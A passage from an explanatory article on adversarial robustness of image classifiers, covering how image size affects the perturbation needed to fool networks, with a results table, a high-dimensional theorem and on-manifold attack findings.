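Where the dimension did fall, the images became more realistic. Samples from most networks looked like noise, but for a few classes in the most robust networks, people could recognise a horse, a dog or a deer. This is the opposite of the pattern in GASTeNv2, if larger classifiers are also more robust. Both results can hold, because these samples are images that a network confidently assigns to a class, while GASTeN looks for images on the decision boundary. But the samples do show that when a classifier confidently accepts a narrower range of images, those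 images can look more natural.

### More pixels, easier attacks

The number of pixels is another possible cause, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied it directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten AI image generators, each set to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks using four architectures, with ordinary training and three kinds of defence for each architecture. For every network, they searched for the smallest change to each image that would fool the network.

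The table shows the results for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. The mean squared error is the average squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool the network on 90% of images. Multiplying this error by the number of pixel values and taking the square root gives the total distance.

| Dataset | Mean squared error, 64 × 64 | Mean squared error, 400 × 400 | Total distance, 64 × 64 | Total distance, 400 × 400 |
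|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mean squared error fell by a factor of 6 to 23, so the typical change per pixel, its square root, shrank by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8. This made attacks on larger images harder to see. The total distance still grew, because the images had 39 times as many pixel values. Whether the boundary gets closer as images get larger therefore depends on the measure. The change per pixel is the better guide to visibility, since it stays about the same when an image and its perturbation are enlarged together.

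Some mathematicians have argued that such closeness is unavoidable in high dimensions. One theorem, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues quote from earlier work by Ali Shafahi and co-authors, says that an image from class $i$ is either misclassified or within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an adversarial example with a probability of at least

$$1 - U_i \frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

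$U_i$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the space of images. If a class were spread evenly over the whole space, $U_i$ would be 1, and over 99% of its images would be within a distance of 1 of a failure, however many pixels they had.

But when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each real class, they found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. $U_i$ then becomes so large that the formula gives a number far below zero, which guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't explain their results, and they leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

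When Kindermans and Staats doubled the squiggle images to 120 by 120 pixels, the best on-manifold attack became weaker, leaving accuracy at 98.62%, while pixel attacks on the ordinary network became stronger. The curves could not vary in any new ways, so all the added dimensions were off the manifold. If photographs behave similarly, larger ones are easier to attack because they have more directions that lead away from the data.

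Input dimension can't explain the pattern in GASTeNv2, where every classifier received the same 784 pixel values. The experiment with resized photographs doesn't isolate classifier size, because ResNet-50 and the much smaller MobileNetV3-Small also differ in design. On the food photographs with ordinary training, fooling the two networks took about the same mean squared error at 64 by 64 pixels (0.0000135 for ResNet-50 and 0.0000125 for MobileNetV3-Small). At 400 by 400, fooling ResNet-50 took nearly four times as much as fooling MobileNetV3-Small, or about twice the change per pixel. If the gap does come from size, tests on 28-by-28-pixel digits may be a poor guide to how much capacity matters for larger images.
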